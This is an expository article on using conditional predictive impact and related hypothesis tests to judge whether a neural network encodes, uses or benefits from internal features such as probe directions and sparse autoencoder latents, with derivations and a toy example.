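# Testing whether a neural network uses a feature: conditional predictive impact and leave-out loss differences

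## What the test measures and what it is asked to show

Conditional predictive impact (CPI) is a statistical test of whether a model predicts an outcome better with the true values of a feature than with stand-in values that carry no extra information about the outcome. David Watson and Marvin Wright devised it for ordinary prediction problems, in which the features are columns of a data table, such as the number of rooms in a house when the outcome is its price. CPI might also supply error rates for a similar question in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained neural networks. Interpretability papers often report that some quantity inside a network represents a concept and that the network uses it, frequently without an error rate for either claim.

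### Features inside a network

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. A language model such as GPT-2 predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and it computes a separate list of activations for every token at every layer.

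A concept may correspond to a direction rather than a single unit. A direction assigns one weight to each unit, so that the weighted sum of the activations gives a single number. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. They wrote prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled the gaps with either positive or negative words, and recorded the activations at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average activations for the negative prompts from the average for the positive ones. Another trains a probe, a small classifier (here a logistic regression) that learns to tell positive from negative prompts using only the activations, and its weights give the direction. In the first layer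 of GPT-2 small, these two directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1%, where 100% means that they point the same way. The least similar pair among the five methods had a similarity of 72.6%, compared with at most 2.4% for a random direction.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled concept to start from. It is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of a few items from a long learned inventory. An encoder turns x into thousands of numbers, the latents, most of them at or near zero for any one token, and a decoder rebuilds x from the latents. Training minimises the average of

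‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ‖enc(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the latents, with a weight λ, which keeps most of them off. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses an SAE with 32,768 latents for a single layer of Pythia-70M. Sentiment might be spread over several latents, with one responding to praise and another to complaints about a plot.

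The target feature is the internal quantity under test, which can be a unit, a probe direction, an SAE latent or a group of these. The other features, which the test leaves unchanged, form the reduced set. Groups are worth allowing for from the start because a concept's direction can shift with the data and the probe's training, and a single direction may not fully capture how a model represents sentiment (*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, 2026).

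### Encoded, used, useful

Reports about such features tend to conflate three claims. Sentiment is *encoded* if someone can extract information about it from the network's activations. The network *uses* the target feature if changing that feature while leaving the reduced set unchanged would change the network's output. The feature is *useful* if using it lowers the network's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions of a chosen outcome are.

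Tigges and colleagues tested all three, with a separate experiment for each. To test encoding, they took the tokens of ordinary web text with the most extreme values along each direction and had GPT-4 label them as positive or negative. The probe direction from GPT-2 small classified these tokens with 89% accuracy. To test use, they ran Pythia-1.4B on phrases from movie reviews and swapped in the sentiment value from a phrase of the opposite kind. The swap reversed the model's prediction 53.5% of the time with their best direction and 16.8% of the time with the probe direction. To test usefulness, they erased the sentiment direction from the activations, which removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews.

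The probe direction did best on the encoding measure and poorly on the use measure, while the direction that did best at swapping scored a slightly lower 86% on encoding. The comparison is imperfect because the two measurements come from different models, and because the method that won at swapping, distributed alignment search, tunes its direction on this kind of swap.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared two ways of predicting how a language model's output changes when a researcher ablates a single SAE latent, that is, sets it to zero. One used a linear probe, which measures how the latent and the output vary together across ordinary prompts. The other used the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activations. Across four language models, and counting only ablations that had some effect,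 the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. Predictions of no change counted as misses, which explains part of the probe's low score. A strong association between a latent and an output is therefore weak evidence about what the network would do if the latent changed.

One of Guo and colleagues' examples also shows that a network can use a feature that makes its prediction worse. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that an association-based score ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The network plainly uses the 23rd-ranked latent, even though it makes the right answer less likely on this prompt. Guo and colleagues picked the example after the fact, so it shows that such cases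 exist but not how common they are.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) simulates DNA sequences and a layer of 32 units, each of which detects one short pattern. A unit is informative if its pattern affects the outcome, and used if it feeds the network's output. Eight units are both, eight are informative but unused, eight are "shortcuts" that are used but uninformative, and eight are neither. With enough data, a test on the activations picks out the informative units whether or not the network uses them. The same test on relevance scores, which trace how much each unit contributes to the output, picks out only the eight that are both informative and used. Simply ranking the units by relevance also selects the shortcuts.

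Enkhbayar's study shows how easily claims about what a network encodes are confused with claims about what it uses. From 512 highly active latents, the method selected 129 that help a logistic regression predict human sentiment labels for movie reviews. The experiment did not use the language model's own predictions, so the selection is evidence about what one layer of Pythia-70M encodes, but it doesn't show whether later layers use those latents. Enkhbayar nevertheless presents the selection as a way to tell "genuine computational features" from "spurious patterns".

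*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measures the usefulness of a neuron in an image classifier directly, by setting the neuron to zero and recording how the accuracy and the loss change. A positive score means the neuron improves the predictions. CPI also compares the loss with a feature intact to the loss with the feature removed, but it has stricter requirements for what replaces the feature.

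### Loss, risk and two kinds of independence

A predictor f takes the features x of an example and returns a guess at its outcome y. The loss L(f, z) is a non-negative number for how bad the guess is on the example z = (x, y). For quantities a common choice is the squared error. For categories it is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that f gave to the correct category. The risk is the expected loss over the whole population of examples:

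R(f, Z) = E[L(f, Z)]

Nobody can observe the risk itself. The usual estimate is the average loss over test examples that played no part in fitting f.

Whether a feature is informative depends on which other features the predictor has. Suppose a second direction in the sentiment layer tracks exclamation marks, and happy reviewers use more of them. This exclamation feature then predicts positive labels by itself, so it is marginally dependent on the label. But it may add nothing once the predictor has the value along the sentiment direction, in which case the feature and the label are conditionally independent given the reduced set. A feature can also be uninformative by itself but informative alongside others. The word "not" might be equally frequent in good and bad reviews, but combined with a feature for the adjective, it separates "not great" from "not bad".

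Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, write the two null hypotheses for a feature X_j, an outcome Y and the remaining features X_−j as

marginal: X_j ⊥ (Y, X_−j)

conditional: X_j ⊥ Y | X_−j

where ⊥ stands for "is independent of". Their marginal version is stricter than the textbook one, which concerns only X_j and Y. Under theirs, a feature fails merely by being correlated with its neighbours, and this is their explanation of why marginal importance scores tend to favour correlated features. Activations within a layer are often strongly correlated, so for a network's internal features the conditional hypothesis is the one that matters.

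### The definition of CPI

The idea behind the test is that if a feature contributes to good predictions, taking it away should make them worse. One way to take it away is to delete it and refit the predictor, a method with the name leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). CPI keeps the predictor and changes the data. Watson and Wright split each example into the target feature X^S, the reduced set X^R and the outcome Y. They then put a knockoff in place of X^S: a synthetic copy, made without looking at the outcome, that keeps the original's correlations with the other features. Both versions of each example go through the same predictor, and the loss difference for example i is

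Δ_i = L(f, replaced example i) − L(f, original example i)

CPI is its expected value, CPI = E[Δ], and the average of Δ_i over the test examples estimates it.

Suppose a classifier reads the activations for a positive review and gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, for a cross-entropy of 0.11. When a knockoff replaces the sentiment value, the probability falls to 0.6 and the loss rises to 0.51, so Δ is about 0.41. The next review is sarcastic, and its label is negative. The true sentiment value is misleading for this review, so the classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.3 with it, compared with 0.5 with the knockoff. The losses are 1.20 and 0.69, so Δ is about −0.51. CPI is the average of Δ over all examples, so a feature can increase the loss on many of them and still have a positive CPI.

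The null hypothesis is that the original data give no lower risk than the replaced data:

H₀: R(f, Z) ≥ R(f, Z̃)

where Z̃ is the data with the replacement in it. This is the same as CPI ≤ 0. Rejecting it, by way of a p-value computed from the loss differences, means concluding that the predictor does better with the real feature.

People often describe this as "removing" the feature, and Watson and Wright write that they remove the predictive information in X^S. The description is accurate if it refers to information, since CPI deletes no column and the predictor still receives a full set of inputs. The test also doesn't refit the predictor, so the predictor can't compensate by relying more on other features. The replacement keeps whatever information the target feature shares with the reduced set, so the test removes only the information that the feature alone could supply.

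A CPI value therefore depends on the predictor as well as the feature. When Watson and Wright tested what predicts house prices in Boston, the share of homes built before 1940 significantly improved the predictions of a support vector machine (a flexible, nonlinear method) but had approximately zero impact on those of a linear model fitted to the same data. They suggest that age matters through an interaction with the number of rooms, which the linear model cannot represent. If a predictor ignores a feature, every Δ_i is zero, no matter how much the feature could improve a better predictor's predictions. The manual for the R package that implements the test, Wright's *Conditional Predictive Impact*, describes a large value as evidence that "the fitted model relies on the feature(s)". In interpretability work, the fitted model may be the network under study or a probe that a researcher trained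 on its activations, and a probe's reliance on a feature is not evidence that the network relies on it.

The CPI also depends on the loss. In a later version of the paper, Watson and Wright added that their null hypothesis is potentially weaker than conditional independence. If the target feature is conditionally independent of the outcome, replacing it with a valid knockoff leaves the risk unchanged and H₀ is true, but H₀ can also be true when the feature is not conditionally independent. Minimizing squared error only requires predicting the average outcome correctly, so a feature that is informative about how widely outcomes scatter, but not about their average, can have a CPI of zero. Watson and Wright consider this an advantage, because someone who only wants a low squared error doesn't need such a feature. It is more of a problem for claims about what a network encodes, since a null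 result under squared error might reflect the choice of loss. They recommend likelihood-based losses, such as cross-entropy, when the whole distribution of the outcome matters.

### Where the test comes from, and where it has been

Watson and Wright released the paper as a preprint in 2019 and published the final version in *Machine Learning* in 2021. The R package cpi reached version 0.1.5 in November 2024, and a newer R package, *xplainfi* (2026), also includes the test. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) uses "CPI" for conditional permutation importance, a closely related quantity computed by drawing the feature's replacement from its distribution given the other features and halving the expected loss difference.

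Watson and Wright built CPI for the inputs of supervised models, which learn from examples with known outcomes. Both of their real applications use such models. The first uses the Boston housing data, with 506 observations and 13 candidate predictors. The second uses gene expression in 94 breast cancer samples, where a random forest (an average over many decision trees) was trained on 13,064 genes to recognise an aggressive subtype called basal-like. In this second application they tested sets of genes instead of single genes, and found 660 of 2,609 sets significant with the false discovery rate held to 5%. Testing a set of genes as one unit is a useful precedent for testing a group of SAE latents. Neural networks appear only in the paper's simulations, where a small network with 20 hidden units is one of four kinds of predictor. Watson and Wright tested only the network's input features,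 not its hidden units.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have applied CPI itself to a network's internal features, though several studies come close. *NeuCEPT* (2022) used knockoffs to select critical neurons in the image classifiers LeNet and VGG, then checked that the selected neurons mattered by adding noise to neurons and measuring accuracy. Enkhbayar later claimed the first application of knockoffs of this type to mechanistic interpretability, using the original knockoff filter. The filter fits one model to the real latents and their knockoffs together, compares the sizes of their coefficients, and returns a list of selected latents. It does not give a loss difference or a confidence interval for any single latent.

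The most similar method is CUTTIE, which the German group tried out on its 32 simulated units. It tests whether a unit in a fixed, trained network is independent of the outcome, given the rest of the layer. On a real network that predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA, it selected 112 of 352 units. Its test statistic, the generalised covariance measure, is calculated by predicting both the outcome and the target unit from the remaining units and checking whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This requires neither knockoffs nor the network's own loss. However, CUTTIE can use any valid test of conditional independence, so CPI could replace this measure if someone could make good enough knockoffs of activations.

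## Choosing the outcome and the predictor

Watson and Wright define CPI for any predictor f and any outcome Y. In most data analysis, both are easy to choose because the outcome is the column the analyst wants to predict and the predictor is a model the analyst has just trained. For a feature inside a neural network, there are more options. The outcome could be an external label, such as whether a human rated a review as positive, or the network's own output. The predictor could be a probe or the network's own later layers. A feature with a large CPI under one combination of outcome and predictor can have a CPI of zero or less under another.

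### Three designs

In the *fitted-probe design*, the outcome is an external label and the predictor is a probe. A researcher trains the probe on the activations from some labelled examples and computes the loss differences on the rest. The test doesn't use the network's later layers. The null hypothesis is that the probe predicts the label no better with the target feature's true values than with the replacement values. Rejecting it supports the claim that the target feature encodes information about the label that the reduced set lacks, and that this probe can extract it. This is Watson and Wright's procedure applied to activations instead of the columns of a table.

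As the house-price example showed, a result holds only for the predictor used to obtain it. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) also notes this limit. Another probe with the same accuracy might rely on other features. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, therefore studied all the models in a class whose losses are within a small margin of a reference model's, and proposed reporting the lowest and highest reliance on a feature across that set. If even the lowest is large, no model in the class can predict well without the feature, which is better evidence of encoding than one probe can give. They showed how to compute this range for linear models, but called computing it for neural networks an open problem.

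In the *output design*, the outcome is the network's own output, such as its score for "positive". The predictor is usually the network itself, rerun from the chosen layer with the replacement value in place. The null hypothesis is that the replacement makes the output no harder to predict. Rejecting it means the network uses the target feature. The calculation uses no labels, so the result can't show whether using the feature makes the network more accurate.

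The predictor in an output design can also be a surrogate, a new model trained to imitate the network's output. A surrogate is the only option when outside researchers can't run the original model. Fisher and colleagues couldn't run COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, so they fitted flexible models to predict its scores from public records in Broward County. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that the class of models they considered contains at least one accurate model that relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. Interpretability researchers usually have the network's weights, so they can avoid this assumption.

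In the *frozen-network design*, the outcome is the true label or the actual next token, and the predictor is the rest of the network, unchanged. The researcher runs the later layers twice on each example, once with the target feature's true value and once with its replacement, and computes the network's ordinary loss both times. The null hypothesis is that the loss is no lower with the true values. Rejecting it means that the network uses the target feature and that this use helps on average. Watson and Wright's algorithm starts by training a predictor, but here the network is already trained. They require that the predictor be fitted without the test examples, so the test examples must not come from the network's training data.

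Fisher and colleagues' *model reliance* closely resembles this design. It is the ratio of a fixed model's loss after scrambling a feature to its loss before, so a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They distinguish it from the common practice of training one model with the feature and another without it. They point out that the difference in loss between the two models does not measure how much either model relies on the feature.

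Researchers have debated a similar choice for Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a prediction among its input features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither of the title's two options is better in general. A different one did better in each of their two real examples, credit risk and biological discovery. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) covers users who have a model's predictions but no access to the model, which leaves only explanations that are true to the data. The Shapley debate is about how to fill in features that the calculation treats as unknown, while the three designs here differ in the outcome and the predictor. Still, a fitted probe is true to the data in much the same sense, the output design is true to the model, and a frozen network's CPI depends on both. The tests on activations and on relevance scores in *Localizing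 predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* differ in a similar way.

### The linear case

Under squared error, a short calculation shows what CPI depends on. Write f for the prediction with the target feature's true value h, and f̃ for the prediction with the replacement h̃. Suppose that h̃ comes from the distribution of the target feature given the reduced set R, and that, given R, it is independent of both h and Y. The loss difference is

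Δ = (Y − f̃)² − (Y − f)² = 2Yf − 2Yf̃ + f̃² − f²

Given R, the predictions f and f̃ have the same distribution, so f̃² and f² cancel on average. Because h̃ is independent of Y given R, the average of Yf̃ is just the average of Y times the average of f. This leaves

CPI = 2 E[Cov(Y, f | R)]

which is twice the average covariance between the outcome and the prediction among examples that share the same reduced set.

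Now let both the outcome and the prediction be linear in the target feature:

Y = βh + a(R) + noise

f = wh + b(R)

Here a and b can be any functions of the reduced set, and the noise averages zero whatever the features are. The weight β describes the data and the weight w describes the predictor. Once R is fixed, a(R) and b(R) are constants and drop out of the covariance. If v is the variance of h given R, then

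CPI = 2βwv

The predictor's other errors, even large ones, therefore don't change this feature's CPI, but they make the estimate noisier. The variance v is small when the reduced set largely determines the feature, so correlated features get low CPI values.

Two published results are special cases. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) proved that for a linear model fitted by least squares, replacing a feature with a draw from its conditional distribution raises the squared error by an average of 2β²v per example. Fisher and colleagues derived a formula for replacing the feature with its value from another, randomly chosen example, which applies to any linear model, including badly fitted ones. This formula also reduces to 2βwv when the features are uncorrelated.

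The formula holds only if the replacement is independent of the original given R. A knockoff can still be positively correlated with the original given R. If that correlation is ρ, the CPI in the linear case shrinks to 2(1 − ρ)βwv, with the same sign.

The values of β and w depend on the design. A probe fitted by least squares on plenty of data learns w = β, so its CPI is 2β²v, which is positive whenever β is not zero. Penalizing large weights makes the probe's w somewhat smaller. If the penalty shrinks w to zero, the CPI is also zero, even though the layer encodes the information. In the output design, the network's output replaces Y, so the outcome depends on the feature through the network's own weight. Therefore β = w, and the CPI is 2w²v. A frozen network keeps the w it learned, which need not equal the β in the data, so its CPI is positive only if β and w are both nonzero and have the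 same sign.

Language models and classifiers normally use cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the argument carries over. For a yes-or-no label, with Y equal to 1 or 0 and f the predicted log-odds of "yes", the cross-entropy is log(1 + eᶠ) − Yf. The first term has the same average for the original and the replacement, so

CPI = E[Cov(Y, f | R)]

For a language model, the CPI is a sum of such covariances, one for each possible next token. A frozen classifier thus has a positive CPI for a feature if the feature tends to shift the log-odds towards the correct answer when the reduced set is held fixed.

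### A toy network with four features

Take a layer with four independent features, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The true outcome and the network's output are

Y = h₁ + h₂ + h₄ + noise

F = h₁ + 0.5h₃ − 0.5h₄

Since the features are independent, v = 1 for each, and the CPI follows directly from the weights.

| Feature | β (data) | w (network) | Fitted probe | Output | Frozen network |
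|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| h₃ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h₄ | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The network uses h₁ exactly as it should given the data, and all three designs give h₁ a CPI of 2. The choice of design would not matter if every feature behaved this way.

The layer encodes h₂, which is as informative about the outcome as h₁, but the network's output doesn't depend on h₂. A probe trained on the layer learns to use h₂, so h₂ has a CPI of 2 in that design, but its CPI is zero in the other two.

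Conversely, the network uses h₃, as the output design shows, but h₃ is unrelated to the outcome, so the fitted probe learns not to use it. The frozen network's CPI for h₃ is also zero, even though h₃ harms the network's predictions by adding irrelevant variation to the output, which accounts for 0.25 of the mean squared error. The replacement for h₃ is equally irrelevant and varies just as much, so it adds 0.25 as well.

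The last feature, h₄, is informative, but the network uses it with the wrong sign. Suppose h₄ is 2 for some example, and the other features and the noise are all zero. The correct answer is 2, the network outputs −1, and the squared error is 9. If the replacement for h₄ is 0, the network outputs 0 and the squared error falls to 4, so the loss difference is −5. The average over all examples is −1. The probe can learn the correct sign, so it gives h₄ the same CPI as h₁. The output design gives 0.5, the same as for h₃, because squaring the weight discards its sign.

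CPI's usual test is one-sided, so it cannot detect harmful use. Suppose the features and the noise are normally distributed, the noise has a variance of 1, and a researcher tests the frozen network on 1,000 examples. The t-statistic, which is the average loss difference divided by its standard error, should be about 9.5 for h₁ and about −10.7 for h₄. Both values are very strong evidence that the network's loss depends on the feature. But the null hypothesis is CPI ≤ 0, so the test rejects it for h₁ and returns a p-value of almost 1 for h₄. A report that lists only the significant features would therefore leave out h₄ along with h₂, which the network ignores. The CPI example in the *xplainfi* documentation specifies the alternative "greater", so its confidence intervals have a lower limit but no upper limit. Researchers who care about harmful use need a two-sided test, or a second test of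 the opposite null hypothesis, and should choose it before they see the sign of the estimate.

Training should make cases like h₄ uncommon. Fisher and colleagues note that a model's reliance on a feature can be below 1, meaning that scrambling the feature improves the model's predictions, if the model treats the feature as positively correlated with the outcome when the correlation is negative. They say such a model is usually suboptimal, because the same class tends to contain a model that does at least as well without relying on the feature. But training only lowers the loss on the training data, so a network may well use some features harmfully on a narrow set of prompts or on new kinds of data, as Gemma-2-9B did with one of its latents on Guo and colleagues' prompt about the language of Turkey.

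A researcher can separate the four features by running both the output and frozen-network designs. A feature that the network ignores has a CPI of zero in both. If a feature has a positive output CPI, its frozen-network CPI is positive when the network's use of it is helpful and negative when that use is harmful. The frozen-network CPI is zero when the use is irrelevant to the outcome or when help on some examples offsets harm on others.

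### Where a p-value adds little

h₂ and h₃ both have a CPI of zero in the frozen network, but for different reasons. Replacing h₂ never changes the output, so every loss difference is exactly zero. Their standard deviation is therefore also zero, which makes the t-statistic zero divided by zero. The output does change every time h₃ is replaced, but the loss differences average out to zero. In the example with 1,000 test examples, their standard deviation is about 3. A test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis for h₃ in about 5% of repeated experiments, but never for h₂.

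The 5% error rate therefore protects against calling a feature useful when the network uses it without benefit. It is not needed to guard against calling a feature used when the network ignores it, because a single nonzero loss difference proves, without sampling error, that the output depends on the feature. If a researcher reports p < 0.05 from a frozen network as evidence that "the network uses this feature", the error rate actually applies to the claim that the feature is useful.

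When the output design uses the network itself as the predictor, a significant result is even less informative. The network predicts its own output perfectly, so the original loss is zero and a replacement can never lower it. Each loss difference is (F − F̃)², where F̃ is the output after the replacement. The null hypothesis of CPI ≤ 0 is therefore true only if no replacement ever changes the output. In a linear network with normally distributed features, the t-statistic is about √(n/2) for n examples and any nonzero weight. With 1,000 examples, it is about 22 for h₁, h₃ and a feature with a weight of 0.001, although their CPIs are 2, 0.5 and 0.000002.

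The size of the effect distinguishes them, and it is natural to compare that size with the variance of the output. With independent features and a linear network, half of a feature's CPI is its contribution to this variance. The toy network's output has a variance of 1.5, of which h₁ contributes 67%, and h₃ and h₄ contribute 17% each. A standard error still shows how precisely the experiment measured these shares.

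The same holds for cross-entropy if the outcome is the network's full set of output probabilities. The expected loss difference for each example is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and changed probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative. This does not hold if the outcome is only the network's most likely token, because a replacement can raise that token's probability and so lower the loss. A surrogate makes errors even on the original data, so its losses can fall as well as rise. A p-value is then informative, but it concerns the surrogate rather than the network.

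### Testing a prediction against plausible replacements

Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, found the same difficulty with the input features of black-box models. A neural network's output is a deterministic function of its inputs, and in a dense network changing any input alters the output at least slightly. So the hypothesis that the output is conditionally independent of a given input is false for every input, before anyone collects data. They replaced it with a null hypothesis about a single prediction. A feature is unimportant for that prediction if the output is no more extreme than expected when the feature's value is drawn at random from a distribution of plausible alternatives, given the other features.

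They propose two tests. The Interpretability Randomization Test draws K replacement values for the feature and runs the model on each. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of replaced outputs at least as large as the real one) / (K + 1)

The One-Shot Feature Test draws only one replacement per feature, which makes it practical when a large generative model has to produce the replacements. It subtracts the output with the feature replaced from the output with the real feature. For an unimportant feature, this difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences estimates how many large positive ones arose by chance. The test uses this estimate to pick a threshold that keeps the estimated share of false discoveries below a chosen level. The guarantee requires the differences to be independent.

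In one simulation, Burns and colleagues trained a two-layer network to add up the absolute values of 25 inputs. Each input had a 30% chance of being important, meaning that it was drawn from a distribution centred on 4 instead of a background distribution. With independent inputs and a target of at most 20% false discoveries, the randomization test found 97.9% of the important inputs with 13.9% false discoveries. The one-shot test found 96.2% with 21.2%, slightly over the target. With correlated inputs, both tests met the target, but the randomization test found only 71.6% of the important inputs and the one-shot test only 61.1%. Both tests did far worse on a second, discontinuous model, which responds only when both inputs in a pair are large. With correlated inputs, the randomization test found none of the important inputs and the one-shot test found 2.5%.

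The network in this simulation uses all 25 inputs every time, so an input that the test correctly declares unimportant has an ordinary value but is still used. The tests by Burns and colleagues are therefore closer to checking whether an input's value is surprising, and whether the surprise matters, than to checking for use as the output design defines it. CPI also averages over many examples, whereas their tests give a separate result for each.

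They then applied the one-shot test to Inception v3, an image classifier, using an inpainting model to fill in patches of 50 photographs. The test selected 72 of the 222 patches they had outlined by hand. Shifting a set of automatically chosen patches by one pixel in each direction changed the selection noticeably. The average overlap between two runs was 0.749, where 1 means identical selections. Some selections were artefacts. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a piece of empty sky lowered it only to 0.811, but the test selected the sky as well, because the inpainting model had filled it with something unrealistic. A bad replacement can make an irrelevant feature look important in any of the three designs that reruns the network.

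For text, one copy of the language model BERT was trained to classify movie reviews and another to suggest replacement words. The test selected about 4% of the 95,518 words in 1,000 reviews, typically words with strong sentiment such as "terrible" and "pleased". This result is plausible, but it doesn't check the error rate, because nobody knows which words the classifier depended on.

### Testing concepts by betting

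Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test concepts inside an image classifier instead of its raw inputs, so their work is closer to a test of internal features. An encoder turns the image into a list of several hundred numbers, and each concept, such as "stripes", has a direction in the space of such lists. The image's score for a concept measures how far its list points in that direction. The outcome is the classifier's score for a class, not the true label. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models instead predict labels from concept scores with a sparse linear model, which is a fitted probe. Teneggi and Sulam object that this explains the new linear model instead of the classifier that people will use.

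Teneggi and Sulam set out three null hypotheses. The global one is that the classifier's output is independent of the concept score. The global conditional one is that the output is independent of the score given the scores for all the other concepts. The local one concerns a single image. It is that, once some other concepts are fixed at their observed values, fixing this concept at its observed value too doesn't change the distribution of the classifier's outputs. Burns and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to the global conditional hypothesis because Teneggi and Sulam use only about 20 concepts. These scores don't determine most of the encoder's list, so the output is not a function of them and the hypothesis can be true.

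Their tests are sequential: they process one example at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The usual explanation is a game in which a gambler bets against the null hypothesis. The gambler starts with a wealth of K₀ = 1, and after round t the wealth is

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v_t κ_t)

where v_t is the fraction that the gambler stakes and κ_t is the payoff, between −1 and 1. (This v_t has no connection to the variance v above.) If the null hypothesis is true, the payoff averages zero and no strategy can be expected to make money. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. At a 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the gambler has multiplied the initial stake by 20.

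Each round of the global conditional test takes one image's output and concept scores, then makes a second version by replacing the score under test with a random draw based on the other scores. The gambler uses a function learned from earlier rounds to tell real combinations from altered ones, and profits when it succeeds. The test rejects faster when dependence is stronger, so Teneggi and Sulam also rank concepts by how quickly it does so.

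This test resembles CPI, but it replaces the concept score in the record without rerunning the classifier on the new score, which matters for claims about use. It measures whether the score and the output are associated, given the other concepts, so it can reject because the score is correlated with some part of the encoder's list that no concept covers. Teneggi and Sulam prove a related result for the global test, that a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept score even if the classifier's weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction. That could not happen in the output design with a rerun network for a feature whose replacement leaves everything else in the layer unchanged.

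One evaluation of the tests used synthetic images of coloured digits and a network that counts each kind with over 99% accuracy. In these images, the number of blue zeros affects the number of green fives, which in turn affects the number of red threes. The number of blue zeros is therefore informative about the number of red threes by itself, but not once the other counts are known. Over 100 repetitions, the conditional test kept its false alarm rate for blue zeros within the 5% level when it used the radial basis function kernel, a flexible way of comparing distributions. With a simpler linear kernel, it almost never rejected any hypothesis, including false ones. With only 100 images, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above the green fives.

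Real classifiers have no such ground truth. Teneggi and Sulam instead used human annotations for ten animal classes, with 20 attributes per class, ten marked as present in the animal and ten as absent. They ran the tests on eight vision-language models and compared each method's ten highest-ranked attributes with the annotations. The F1 score, which here equals the share of those ten attributes that annotators had marked as present, was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the global conditional test and 0.53 for the concept bottleneck models. Picking ten of the 20 attributes at random would score 0.5 on average, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance on this measure.

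The local test did much better on photographs of birds, with F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.93. It generates new encoder outputs that match the chosen concepts and runs the classifier on them, although in this experiment the concept values came from human annotations instead of the models. Both experiments score the test against whether the animal has the attribute, as a proxy for whether the classifier depends on it. If a classifier recognised polar bears by the snow around them, the test would score badly even if it correctly identified what the classifier used.

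## Choosing what is held fixed, and the problem of redundant features

The features in the toy network were independent, so it made no difference which of them the test held fixed. Activations in a real layer are correlated, so a feature's CPI can be large or zero depending on the reduced set, even with the same outcome, predictor and data. A CPI result therefore describes only what the target feature adds to a particular reduced set.

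### Options for the reduced set

A probe direction is a unit vector u, and its value for an activation vector x is h = u·x. The strictest choice of reduced set is the rest of the layer, which a researcher gets by replacing x with x − hu to project the direction out. In a layer of 128 units this leaves 127 dimensions, and the test checks whether h improves prediction beyond all of them together. A weaker choice is a list of named concepts, such as a review's length, its topic and its number of exclamation marks. The test then checks whether the direction improves prediction beyond those concepts, but a direction that passes may only be tracking a concept that nobody listed. The weakest choice is to hold nothing fixed. Watson and Wright allow an empty reduced set, in which case the test checks whether the feature predicts the outcome by itself.

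A researcher testing an SAE latent can condition on all the other latents in the dictionary, much like conditioning on the rest of the layer, but there may be tens of thousands of them. The researcher can also condition on a preselected subset, such as the highly active latents that Enkhbayar kept.

Short lists work well with a probe, because a researcher can train it on only the listed features. A frozen network needs a full set of activations, so the unlisted features must also have values. If the researcher leaves them unchanged, the target's replacement value may be inconsistent with them and produce activations that never occur in practice. If the researcher resamples them along with the target, they become part of the target.

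### When the reduced set is too small

Suppose the outcome is Y = h + noise, and a bystander feature b has correlation ρ with h but is otherwise unrelated to Y. Both features have variance 1. A probe trained on b alone learns a weight of ρ, which gives b a CPI of 2ρ², or 1.62 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.5 for ρ = 0.5. Even at ρ = 0.5, with normally distributed features and noise of variance 1, the test has an 80% chance of declaring b significant with about 100 examples. Adding h to the reduced set lowers the probe's weight on b to zero, so b's CPI is also zero.

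If a frozen network doesn't use b, b's CPI is zero with any reduced set. Its CPI is also zero when the network uses both features equally, with f = 0.5h + 0.5b, because b adds no information about the outcome once h is known. But if the researcher draws the replacement for b without regard to h, the expected squared error rises from 1.05 to 1.5 at ρ = 0.9, making b look useful.

*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* simulates uninformative units that are correlated with informative ones. When the correlation was 0.5, a test that held nothing fixed made at least one false rejection in nearly every large sample. Conditioning on the rest of the layer kept the proportion of samples with a false rejection close to the intended 5%.

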